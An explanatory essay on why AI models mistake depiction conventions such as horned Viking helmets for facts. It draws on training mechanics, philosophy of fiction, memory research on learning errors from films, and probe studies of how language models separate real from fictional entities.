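# Teaching AI models to tell how things are depicted from how they were

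## Why can a model mistake a way of showing something for a fact?

AI models learn about the world largely from records people made, such as novels, news reports, encyclopedias, films, paintings and photographs. Many of these records follow a depiction convention, a regular way of showing something in fiction, casting or art that need not match how the thing is or was. Language models and image or video generators can learn the convention along with the facts. Researchers have begun to ask whether models can learn to separate the two, and what kind of training would help.

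The horned Viking helmet makes a good first case because historians have traced the image and archaeologists have looked for the object. In 1875 Carl Emil Doepler, Richard Wagner's costume designer, drew cow-horn helmets for the first full staging of the *Ring of the Nibelung*, which opened at Bayreuth the next year. *The Invention of the Viking Horned Helmet* (Frank, 2000) explains that Doepler gave the horns to figures of Germanic legend, not to Vikings. He found support in commentaries on the Roman historian Tacitus, whose early editors had lumped the ancient Germans together with the horn-wearing Gauls. Artists who drew Vikings then mostly preferred wings. The hero of *Erling the Bold*, a children's novel of 1869, wears a helmet with hawk's wings, and all eight illustrated editions before 1880 show him that way. Horns appear in the ninth, published in 1890. By 1900 horns meant "Viking"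 in advertisements, popular histories and children's books.

Nobody has ever found a horned helmet from the Viking Age, according to the archaeologist Ingrid Ystgaard in Science Norway's *No, the Vikings didn't wear helmets with horns*. The well-preserved helmet from Gjermundbu in Norway, which dates from about 950 to 975, has no horns. Caple (2020), in *The Yarm Helmet*, showed that a helmet of plain riveted iron plates from northern England is also an original from the 9th to 11th century, so the National Museum of Denmark's *Viking helmets* is out of date in calling the Gjermundbu helmet the only one to survive. Horned helmets do exist from far earlier, including two bronze ones that went into a Danish bog in about 900 BC, according to Live Science's *Horned 'Viking' helmets were actually from a different civilization, archaeologists say*.

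A tapestry from the Oseberg burial, early in the Viking Age, shows figures in horned helmets, and the Danish museum allows that some people may have worn them for display or in religious rituals. A model should therefore learn that there is no good evidence Vikings fought in horned helmets, rather than the slightly broader popular correction that no Viking ever wore one.

### Three kinds of convention

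The helmet is one of the things authors and designers have invented, and language models have repeated others as fact. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions meant to draw popular errors from a model. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his stories.

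Casting works differently, because the person on the screen stands for somebody who existed. In *Lawrence of Arabia*, Peter O'Toole, who was over six feet tall, played T. E. Lawrence, who was about five foot five. The desert, camels and robes may be close to the truth, but the face and height are O'Toole's.

Some ways of showing the past come from the medium, without anyone needing to invent or choose them. Black-and-white film shows the 1930s in grey, and engravings show earlier centuries in fine black lines. Greek and Roman workshops painted much of their marble sculpture, but most of the paint wore off, so the statues are white in museum photographs. Those photographs accurately show the statues as they are now. Image generators pick up habits like these. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) found that they add stylistic cues to images of past eras that the prompt never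 mentioned.

The difference matters for any remedy. Teaching a model to distrust fiction would help it with Asimov's laws but not with the statues, because a museum photograph is about as documentary as a picture can be.

### What training does

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that really came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) calls the resulting systems "next-word predictors". Nothing in the training procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a line from a Viking romance changes the weights in the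 same way as a line from an excavation report.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this first stage, pretraining, as learning the distribution of language in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". A second stage, post-training, adjusts the model towards answers that people or other models prefer, and the paper cites several such methods that reduce common misconceptions. A finished chatbot therefore doesn't simply reproduce its corpus, but post-training has to counteract what the model learned in pretraining.

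Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is highly probable given the training text, so that a better predictor produces it more readily. When they asked GPT-3 models of several sizes what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Their best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. That model was also a GPT-3 from 2020, before today's post-training, so the scores should not be read as current. It is still true that a model can get better at its training task while becoming less truthful.

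A model's weights store what it learned in training. The context is what a user supplies in the prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a document, and it affects the current answer without changing the weights. Lin and colleagues, for example, changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably by changing only the prompt. A user can likewise tell a model in context that a picture comes from an opera, but this helps only if the model already learned something in training about how operas treat history.

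Most image generators learn by removing noise from pictures. The training program adds random noise to a picture and gives the model the noisy version with a caption, a text that describes the picture. It then adjusts the weights so that the model removes the noise better. After training, the model starts from pure noise, and the user's prompt replaces the caption. A model can also learn from pictures before it learns from captions. In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on about 220 million samples, of which more than 90% were images without any outside caption, so it learned what pictures look like before it learned which words go with them. They report that 98% of the samples were real images. "Real" here means not synthetic, so the term covers film stills as well as documentary photographs.

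Who writes the captions matters a good deal. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes captions from the web as short, noisy and "focused on context rather than visual content". Developers now mostly use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) to write new, dense descriptions. *GPIC* (2026), a corpus of 100 million images, uses machine-written captions rather than source metadata or the text attached to pictures on web pages, and Chen and colleagues had their captions written "from image content alone".

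Replacing captions that give a picture's source with captions that describe its contents helps a generator draw what people ask for, but it may well make it harder for a model to tell convention from fact. "Hunding, Bayreuth, 1876" describes a picture poorly but clearly identifies where it comes from. "A bearded man in a horned helmet grips a spear" describes the picture well but leaves out its source.

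Some developers keep part of the lost information. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the captioning model also records each image's type and style as structured data, which comes close to a source label. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds "knowledge captions", which include background that the picture does not show. That background could help, or it could reinforce the convention. *Lens* (2026) prompts its captioner to name well-known celebrities and characters. Given a still from *Lawrence of Arabia*, a captioner might write "Peter O'Toole", "T. E. Lawrence" or both. If it writes only "T. E. Lawrence", the generator learns to associate O'Toole's face with Lawrence's name.

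Captions also leave out what seems obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" rather than counting the people standing behind the field. Negations are especially rare. The paper estimates that 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of web pictures with their captions, contain a negation that actually describes the image. So captions may mention horns when a helmet has them, but hardly anybody will have captioned a museum photograph "Viking helmet without horns".

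### The mixture

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let *d* be a record, *w* the way the world is, and *s* the source type, meaning the kind of record: a novel, a news report, a film still, a painting, a documentary photograph. What a record contains depends on the world and also on the source type, which gives the probability p(d | w, s). If the source types make up shares p(s) of the training data, then records in the whole collection follow

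p(d | w) = Σₛ p(s) p(d | w, s).

The sum runs over all source types. A learner that ignores *s* fits the left-hand side, the pooled mixture, and treats it as a description of the world. Even a model that matched its training data perfectly would have learned this.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 pictures of Vikings.

| Source type | Pictures | With horns | Rate |
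|---|---|---|---|
| Film and cartoon | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Museum | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| All together | 1,000 | 420 | 42% |

A generator that fits the pool will put horns on 42% of its Vikings. That figure depends on the mix of pictures in the collection, and it is neither the rate among real Vikings nor the rate in films. If the developers had gathered 300 film pictures and 700 museum pictures, the pooled rate would have been 18%, though the Vikings and the film-makers would have been the same.

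If each picture has a label giving its source type, the model can learn separate rates of horned helmets for museum pictures and cartoons. A user who asks for a museum picture then gets helmets without horns, and a user who asks for a cartoon gets horns 60% of the time, as in real cartoons. Following a convention isn't an error when the user wants it. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a student design for an exhibition at the National Museum of Denmark in which a chatbot, playing a Viking sorceress, told visitors' fortunes in verse. The prophecies were probably all false and misled nobody. The paper also notes that language models match a style much more easily than they get facts right.

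A learner can't tell from the label alone which rate to believe, because two explanations fit the labelled pictures equally well. Either Vikings wore no horns and film-makers add them, or Vikings wore horns and museums leave them out. To choose, the learner must know how often each source type would show horns if Vikings had worn them and if they hadn't. Suppose film-makers would draw horns 60% of the time whatever Vikings wore. Then the 420 horned pictures are equally probable under both explanations and can't help the learner choose. Suppose also that half of all museum pictures would show horns if Vikings had commonly worn them. Then ten independent museum pictures without horns are 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more probable if Vikings wore no horns, and three hundred leave no room for doubt.

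Source awareness means using a record's source type to decide how far to take its content as fact. The labels make this possible, but a model has to learn elsewhere how films and museums present things. It can learn this from many other subjects on which the two differ, or from texts that discuss how film-makers work.

Pictures often have no labels, but a model can partly rely on style instead, since drawings are easy to recognise. Suppose the 700 film and cartoon pictures consist of 200 drawings and 500 film stills, with horns in 60% of each group, and the stills look just like museum photographs of costumed figures. A model that sets aside the drawings still has 800 photographic pictures, 300 of them with horns. Its estimate is therefore 37.5%, compared with 42% if it had used every picture, so most of the error remains.

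If style reveals nothing about the source, a model cannot tell the two source types apart. Suppose 42% of the pictures show horns. The pictures could be split 70:30 between the two types, with horns in 60% of the first group and none of the second, or they could all come from a single accurate source depicting a people of whom 42% wore horns. Ten times as many pictures of the same kind would make the 42% estimate more precise but would not help the model choose between these explanations.

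Real generators do show in-between rates of this sort. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview depict people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. Of the 2,060 images, 28.4% showed traditional dress, which in several cases would get in the way of the activity. That rate is not a reliable measure of the training mixture, because some of the convention entered in context, after training. One of the two models rewrites the user's prompt before drawing, and the word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for images with traditional dress, compared with 16.6% of those for the other images.

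### Why not leave the fiction out?

A developer who dropped films and novels to avoid this mistake would lose a lot of training data. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's language model LLaMA were fiction.

It would also throw away much that is true. Erling the Bold never lived, and his hawk's wings are invented, but in any such tale seawater is cold, swords cut, sons are younger than their fathers and a man who has been insulted may want revenge. Most of the background facts in a story are also true outside it. Philosophers of fiction have tried to say exactly which facts carry over. Much of this is so widely known that people seldom write it down as fact. Kamath and colleagues repeat a standard example, that the words "people murder" are more common in text than "people breathe".

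Roland and So tried to measure what novels contribute to a language model. They trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words, on two billion words each. One copy was trained only on Wikipedia, and the other on three-quarters Wikipedia and one-quarter novels. On Wikipedia articles that neither had seen, the copy trained with novels did slightly worse overall, filling in 63% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65%. But it did better on "you", "she" and "him", and on "know", "want" and "could". It had apparently learned from the novels to keep track of people and what they know and want. BERT is small and old, so the experiment indicates what a model might lose without novels, but not how much a current model would lose.

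*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) made a trained model unlearn one kind of data at a time. After unlearning books, the model scored 46.7 on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with between 57 and 65 after unlearning other material, such as economics or C++ code. The books were not all fiction, so the lower score can't be attributed to novels alone.

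Filtering every novel, cartoon and opera photograph out of the training data would not remove horned Viking helmets, because such conventions also appear in sober reference works. Frank gives two examples. *A Complete Guide to Heraldry*, first published in 1909 and in print again in 1978, describes a pair of bull's horns as a recognised helmet ornament of Viking days. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 describes Viking headpieces with wings and bulls' heads.

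## How do people separate what a story shows from what happened?

Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories agree that Holmes has a liver, though Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions it. They also agree that no such detective ever lived in Baker Street. Philosophers have tried to explain why the first judgement is correct, and psychologists have tested how well people keep the two kinds of judgement apart when they answer questions later.

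### What is true in a story

"Holmes lived in Baker Street" is false as history but correct as a quiz answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes a common view that the sentence is short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". That still leaves unexplained what makes something true in a story. The text doesn't have to state it, since Holmes has a liver in the stories even though they never mention one. But readers can't add every real fact to the text either, because one real fact is that Baker Street had no detective called Holmes.

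The philosopher David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), started from what a storyteller does. Conan Doyle pretended to be a doctor named Watson, publishing truthful memoirs. Lewis therefore considers possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which somebody tells the same story as known fact. There are many of these, and in some of them Holmes has no liver. What counts is which of them are most like ours. If F is a story and φ is a claim, then

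A claim is true in a story if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, some world where the claim is true is more like ours than every world where it is false.

In the stories, Holmes has a liver, because they give no reason to depart from the real world, where people have livers. The stories leave open whether his is of average size.

Lewis tested the idea on "The Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake killed a woman by coming down a dummy bell-rope to her bed. Many readers think Conan Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reprints a passage from Lewis containing the objection that this viper is not a constrictor and cannot move in the way needed to climb a rope, so it must have reached the victim another way. In the worlds closest to ours, vipers move as they do here, so it would be true in the story that Holmes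 got the case wrong, and Lewis pointed out that Conan Doyle never quite states that Holmes was right.

Most readers will find that result strange, and Lewis offered a second version that avoids it. This version replaces our world with the worlds in which everything the author's community openly believed is true. A belief is open if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. In the worlds that Conan Doyle's public believed in, nothing stops a swamp adder from climbing a rope, and Holmes solved the case.

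Each version has awkward consequences. Under the first, if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, he had that many in the Holmes stories too. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, cites one philosopher who finds it absurd that facts about the 2016 American election are true in the Holmes stories, and another who accepts it. Under the second, no exact number of hairs is true in the stories, since nobody had a belief about it, but God exists in any Victorian novel that never raises the matter. Lewis did not choose between the versions, and thought each captured how some people talk about fiction.

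The choice matters when, for example, an adventure novel of about 1900 mentions Viking helmets without describing them. The helmets in the story are plain under the first version but may well have horns under the second, since the public expected horns by then. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) later allowed for a further background, which is other stories. If a tale about a dragon called Scrulch never mentions fire, it is still true within the tale that Scrulch breathes it, because the audience has learned this depiction convention from other tales.

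### Import and export

Lewis's two versions are about what readers bring into a story, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler called importing in a 2000 paper. She called the reverse exporting, which means taking a claim out of a story and believing it of the real world. Readers import a fact when they assume that Holmes has a liver. Somebody who finishes "The Speckled Band" convinced that vipers climb ropes has exported a false claim. Conan Doyle's first readers may have done the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the public probably did not believe this about swamp adders until it read the story and trusted the author.

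Readers sometimes refuse to accept what an author tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* discusses a sentence by the philosopher Kendall Walton in which a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. People who accept flying cars and talking mice will not accept this as true even in the story, and treat it as the narrator's opinion. Gendler argued that readers suspect the author wants them to apply the moral to the real world. Readers don't have this suspicion when the claim is about how snakes move.

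Many of the conclusions readers draw about the real world from stories are sound. As Lewis noted, an author and readers may have an understanding that a story's general background matches the facts, and readers who know the author is well informed can learn from it. Historical novels depend on something like this. But the author may be mistaken, or may exploit that understanding to deceive them. A careful reader would have to judge each claim separately and remember where it came from.

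### Keeping the claim and losing the source

The standard psychological account of how people remember where a claim came from is the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. According to the summary in *Monitoring what is real*, memories are not labelled with their source, so people infer it from other features of the memory, such as its sounds and colours, its time and place, or what they were thinking. Somebody who remembers the sound of a news item but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio.

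People can remember a claim and still get its source wrong. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that people find it harder to remember a source than the item itself, and that similar sources are especially easy to confuse. For example, it would be hard to remember whether a detail about a battle came from a costume drama or a documentary reconstruction. A model had the same trouble with the film stills in the last section, which looked just like museum photographs.

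People also guess where they learned something based on what they expect from each source. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses work well only when the world matches people's expectations. People who expect dates to come from textbooks, for example, will probably attribute a wrong date they read in a novel to a textbook.

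Even a perfect memory for sources would not be enough to separate fact from fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information* (2023) points out that one source can contain both, such as an educational children's book that mixes fantasy with real information. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned it. The paper proposes that people combine reasoning about the content, source monitoring, and a direct association between the memory and the idea of fiction. It holds that these mostly keep fact and fiction apart but let some information from fiction through.

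### Errors from stories

In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world and, after a short delay, took a general knowledge test. Participants used the stories to answer the questions, even where a story contradicted fairly well-known facts.

Knowing the right answer beforehand does not fully protect people from picking up a story's errors. *More than true or false* describes a later experiment in which Lisa Fazio and colleagues asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing plausible errors on these points and then answered the questions again. Some gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had earlier answered correctly.

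Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried three ways to keep readers from picking up errors from stories. They first warned students that fiction contains errors, but the students relied on the stories as much as before. Reading may have left too little attention for checking, so in the second experiment everybody got the warning and some read easier stories, written for roughly twelve-year-olds instead of school leavers. This made no difference. In the third experiment, readers had to check for errors after every sentence, which reduced their mistakes but did not eliminate them. Dreyer (2013), who summarised the work for the site OnFiction, reports that readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

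That last figure is small, but forgetting to check can't explain it, because the readers had judged the claim to be wrong and later gave it as an answer anyway. The source-monitoring account would predict this if the claim stays in memory and the judgement fades.

### Errors from films, and which warnings help

In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues ran a version of the experiment closer to how people encounter history. Students studied short, accurate texts on historical subjects and watched clips from popular films about some of them. Each clip lasted about five minutes and contained one detail that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it. The clip from *The Last Samurai*, for instance, shows American soldiers coming to Japan to train the Imperial Army, whereas the Japanese in fact hired French advisers. A week later the students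 took a test on the texts.

When film and text agreed, watching the film increased correct recall by about 50% over reading the text alone, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*. When they disagreed, students often gave the film's version, in some cases as much as 50% of the time. The first figure is a relative improvement and the second is a share of answers, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The test asked about the texts, which were all correct. A language model that repeats a film's version of events after training on an accurate history makes the same mistake as these university students.

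A second experiment, with 54 more students, showed the same pattern. Jarrett (2009), in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*, reports that the students who repeated a film's error were often confident in it, and sometimes wrongly attributed it to the text, a more reliable source than the film. The study used short clips, each with a planted contradiction, so its percentages don't measure how much of what the public believes about history comes from films.

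Before each clip, Butler and colleagues gave students no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error in that clip. The general warning did not prevent students' errors. Butler told the university that the specific warning completely cancelled the clips' misleading effect, but the paper's abstract reports only a substantial reduction.

The general warning did so little because it applied equally to the clip's one true detail and its one false one. A student who responded by distrusting the whole clip would have avoided the error but lost the help with the true detail. Only the specific warning identified which detail was false. A general disclaimer on the documents used to train a language model has the same problem.

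The students had an accurate text on the same subject, so in principle they could have found the errors themselves. History teachers sometimes set this as an exercise. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012), in *Positive and Negative Effects of Monitoring Popular Films for Historical Inaccuracies*, tested this approach in two experiments, again with one contradiction in each film. The experimenters told some viewers to watch for inaccuracies. Those viewers picked up as much misinformation as the others, and sometimes repeated even the errors they had detected. Viewers made substantially fewer errors when the experimenters told them afterwards what the inaccuracies were.

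Scientific American's *We're Only Human* suggests that the specific warnings work because students store the film's error already marked as false, so they later recall the claim and its correction together. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments recorded the students' answers, not what they had stored in memory.

The timing of a warning seems to matter less than its content. Higham and colleagues (2017) warned people only after they had taken in misinformation about an event. Telling them that some of what they had heard was wrong did not eliminate the misinformation's effect on their answers, but telling them which test questions were affected did. This held both when people chose between two answers and when they recalled the answer themselves.

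*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* reports on people who keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted. Warning them about this tendency in detail reduced their reliance more than reminding them that the media don't always check facts. Their reliance fell further when the researchers also gave them a plausible alternative account of what had happened, but some of it remained.

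## Do language models know which people, places and things are fictional?

People who pick up a false belief about snakes from a novel usually still know that Sherlock Holmes never lived. Researchers can test whether a language model knows this too by asking it "Is Sherlock Holmes real or fictional?", supplying the start of the answer, "It is", and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Recent chat models do well on this test. It is harder to say how they do it, and whether the same ability would help them with false depictions of real things, such as Vikings in horned helmets.

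### The real-or-fictional test

For a person, place or thing *e*, the model's score is

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

Reality separation is the average score of real things minus the average score of fictional or invented ones. A model that tells them apart perfectly gets 1, and a model that can't tell them apart gets 0.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) paired 24 famous fictional things with real ones of the same type, so that a model couldn't score well just by recognising the topic. They paired Hogwarts with Eton College, Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle, and Darth Vader with the actor Alec Guinness. The average for Qwen3-8B, a small chat model from Alibaba, was 0.994 for the real things and 0.002 for the fictional ones. Its reality separation, the difference between the two averages, was 0.992.

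Another list paired real things with names that nobody had used before, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". The separation on this list was 0.938. Most of the drop came from the real things, whose average fell to 0.946, perhaps because they included fairly obscure ones such as the fossa (a Madagascan carnivore) and the spice asafoetida.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the names of people, AI systems, companies, places and objects, of which 50 were real, 49 came from famous fiction and 47 were made up. Before any further training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. It scored 0.848 for separating real names from famous fictional ones and 0.874 for separating them from made-up ones. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored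 0.865 and 0.780.

Nutter and colleagues wanted to measure how much certain kinds of further training damage the separation, so they needed questions that an undamaged model answers correctly. They tried fifteen wordings and kept the seven that worked best on both models. They also dropped five things that Llama got wrong. Some of the rejected wordings gave almost no separation, including one that asked whether something was "a character or thing from fiction, or from the real world", which most people would find just as clear as the wordings that worked. The baseline figures therefore show what these models can do with well-chosen wordings, and the same models might appear unable to tell fictional things from real ones if the question were worded differently.

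The score also ignores every word except "real" and its opposite, which together typically received less than 5% of the probability in most of the seven wordings. To see whether this mattered, the researchers let the models write out their answers and had another model judge them. The separation between real and fictional was sharper in these answers. When answers that committed to neither side were left out, Qwen3-14B treated 99.7% of real things as real, compared with 0.9% of famous fiction and 1.4% of made-up names. Llama-3.3-70B treated more of the made-up names as real, about 11%.

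### What probes add

A model might have learned only how to answer this sort of quiz question. Researchers use linear probes to test whether the distinction between real and fictional is also present in the computation that leads to the answer.

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If **z** is the list of activations, the probe computes

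f(**z**) = **w** · **z** + b

and answers "true" when the result is above zero. Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant b using statements they have already labelled true or false, and leave the model itself unchanged. If such a simple classifier can then sort new statements, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form.

Nutter and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 statements about translations, the sizes of numbers, cities and general facts, then applied them to sentences such as "Harry Potter exists in the real world." The separation between real and made-up things was much weaker than in the quiz. For Qwen3-14B, the probes gave real things an average of 76% and made-up ones 45%. They would rank a randomly chosen real thing above a randomly chosen made-up one about 84% of the time.

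The same paper reports that its probes distinguish real things from made-up names more easily than from famous fiction. In copies of Llama-3.3-70B given one kind of further training, the probes ranked a real thing above a made-up one 92% of the time, but above a famous fictional one only 74% of the time.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five sorts of truth, including empirical facts ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level") and facts within stories ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one sort also worked well on the others. A probe trained only on facts about the real world will therefore tend to accept the sentence about Frodo, which is true in the story. It detects something like correctness within the world a sentence describes, real or fictional, so its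 output doesn't show whether Frodo exists.

Ying and colleagues also found patterns in the activations that each indicate truth for only one type of statement. The pattern specific to fiction distinguishes correct from incorrect claims about stories. This would help a model answer questions about literature, but source awareness requires it to distinguish stories from reports.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes to plausible falsehoods that people believed in past eras, and warns that a truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. This further weakness matters for depiction conventions because they can be plausible falsehoods too, such as the idea that Vikings wore horned helmets.

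### Why familiarity matters

A model can correctly classify Harry Potter as fictional because it has stored a lot about him, including that he is a character. With the Ondari River, its only possible clue is that the name matches nothing it has stored.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined activations inside Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as it completed sentences about the heights of mountains. The model gave the correct height for Mount Cook in New Zealand, 3,724 metres. For "Mount Silverhorn", an invented mountain, it gave about 2,800 metres with nearly as much confidence. The activations differed more than the answers did. Everest activated "Nepal", "Tibet" and "Himalaya", while Silverhorn activated only round numbers. The researchers found an absence of stored facts about Silverhorn but no signal that marked it as fictional. They caution that a fact could be present too faintly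 for their method to detect.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested whether this difference affects how firmly models hold on to true statements. They used statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. For cities, the four kinds were:

- true: Surat is in India
- false: Palembang is in the Dominican Republic
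- fictional: Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean
- invented: Norminsk is in Jamoates

The model has probably read about SpongeBob, so the fictional statements are familiar to it, while the invented ones are new. In the study's current version, which covers 21 models, the researchers first recorded which true statements each model accepted. They then changed the assumptions so that either the fictional or the invented statements also counted as true, and tested the model again. The retraction rate is the share of previously accepted true statements that the model gave up.

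When the researchers made the change in context, by altering the prompt, the median retraction rates were as follows.

| Statements that now count as true | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Only those true in the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with names spelled like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names spelled like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |

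Accepting that Norminsk, an invented city, is in Jamoates made the typical model abandon about half of its correct statements about real cities. Accepting Bikini Bottom, which comes from existing fiction, made it abandon at most about half as many. Spelling doesn't explain the difference, because invented names had a larger effect even when they were spelled much like the names from fiction. The difference was smaller for medicines.

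Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps keep truth judgements stable. A model that has read a lot about Bikini Bottom can treat it as a special case, whereas a statement about Norminsk looks like a fact about an obscure real town. Consistent with this explanation, many of the true statements that models stopped classifying as true involved rare words such as "ptomaine", or ambiguous names such as Lima, which is in the United States if one means the city in Ohio. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity is correlated with other factors, such as how often a model has memorised a statement.

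The study also ran the experiment on the activations, by retraining a probe with the changed labels. Retraction rates were below 8% for all three subjects, and the order of the statement types was less consistent. The study's first version, from November 2025, used sixteen models and reported that up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements about word meanings flipped. The probe results evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so the prompting results are better evidence for the effect of familiarity.

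### How could predicting words teach the difference?

Novels aren't labeled as fiction on every page, and next-word training doesn't require a model to sort them from reports. Two arguments that predate current models lead to opposite expectations about what a model could learn from this training.

Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that predicting a text well requires inferring who probably wrote it, and what that person believes and wants. The same reasoning applies to genre. What probably follows "The dragon lowered its head and" depends on whether the text is a fantasy novel or a guide to the wildlife of Komodo. A model that identifies the genre will predict better, so training should push it to do so.

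Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model cannot learn what text is about from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages well enough to stand in for one of them. When the other person meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with things. On this view, a model could learn to put the word "fictional" after Harry Potter's name without understanding what it would mean for him to exist.

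In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that fits Andreas's account. They suppose that false statements tend to appear together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

In their simplest version, every text states two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose that the model has memorised the correct facts and that there are a great many possible wrong ones. Knowing which kind of text it is reading then reduces its average prediction error on the second fact by

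H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The saving is a full bit if half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even that was enough. Small models trained on texts that were 99% correct memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly tell from their activations whether a text was correct. If every text was correct, these models never developed the distinction. A developer who removed all the false texts might therefore also remove what a model needs in order to learn to recognise them.

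There is less evidence that false statements cluster together in real text. In about 71,000 mentions of events in news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two mentions labelled "certainly false" shared an article about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels normally mark events that a text presents as not having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count even though it says nothing false. A test on Llama-3-8B is more persuasive. The probability the model gave to the correct ending of a factual sentence was about four and a half times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

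These results support Andreas, since nobody told the models which texts were false. They also show a limit that Bender and Koller would expect. In the experiment, the "true" fact about a subject is the one the training data states most often. If most texts described Vikings as wearing horned helmets, the same mechanism would treat a plain helmet as the mistake.

Work on how models follow stories doesn't settle the dispute either. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even fairly small models keep track of the things in a story as it unfolds, and that large ones do so more accurately than people. They do this even when the things have nonsense names, so they can't be relying only on which words usually go together. But they are tracking the situation the text describes, and that task is the same whether or not the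 situation ever existed.

The Harry Potter result is consistent with both views. A model could answer correctly by working out which texts are fiction, or by repeating the many reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites that describe Harry Potter as a fictional character.

### What the novels contributed

If Andreas is right, training on novels should teach a model how novels are written, as well as more words. Roland and So's twin BERT models allow a rough check, since one was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. The model trained with novels did better on pronouns in Wikipedia articles but worse on names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words with the largest declines. A novelist can give a name to anybody, but in an encyclopedia it usually belongs to a particular person about whom there are facts to learn.

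On novels that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on fiction filled in 66% of hidden words correctly, compared with 54% for the other. Roland and So then picked fifty passages, each by a different author, where training on fiction had helped most. All fifty had more than one character, talking, thinking or touching. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue. Predicting the next words of such a scene depends on what one character thinks another intends.

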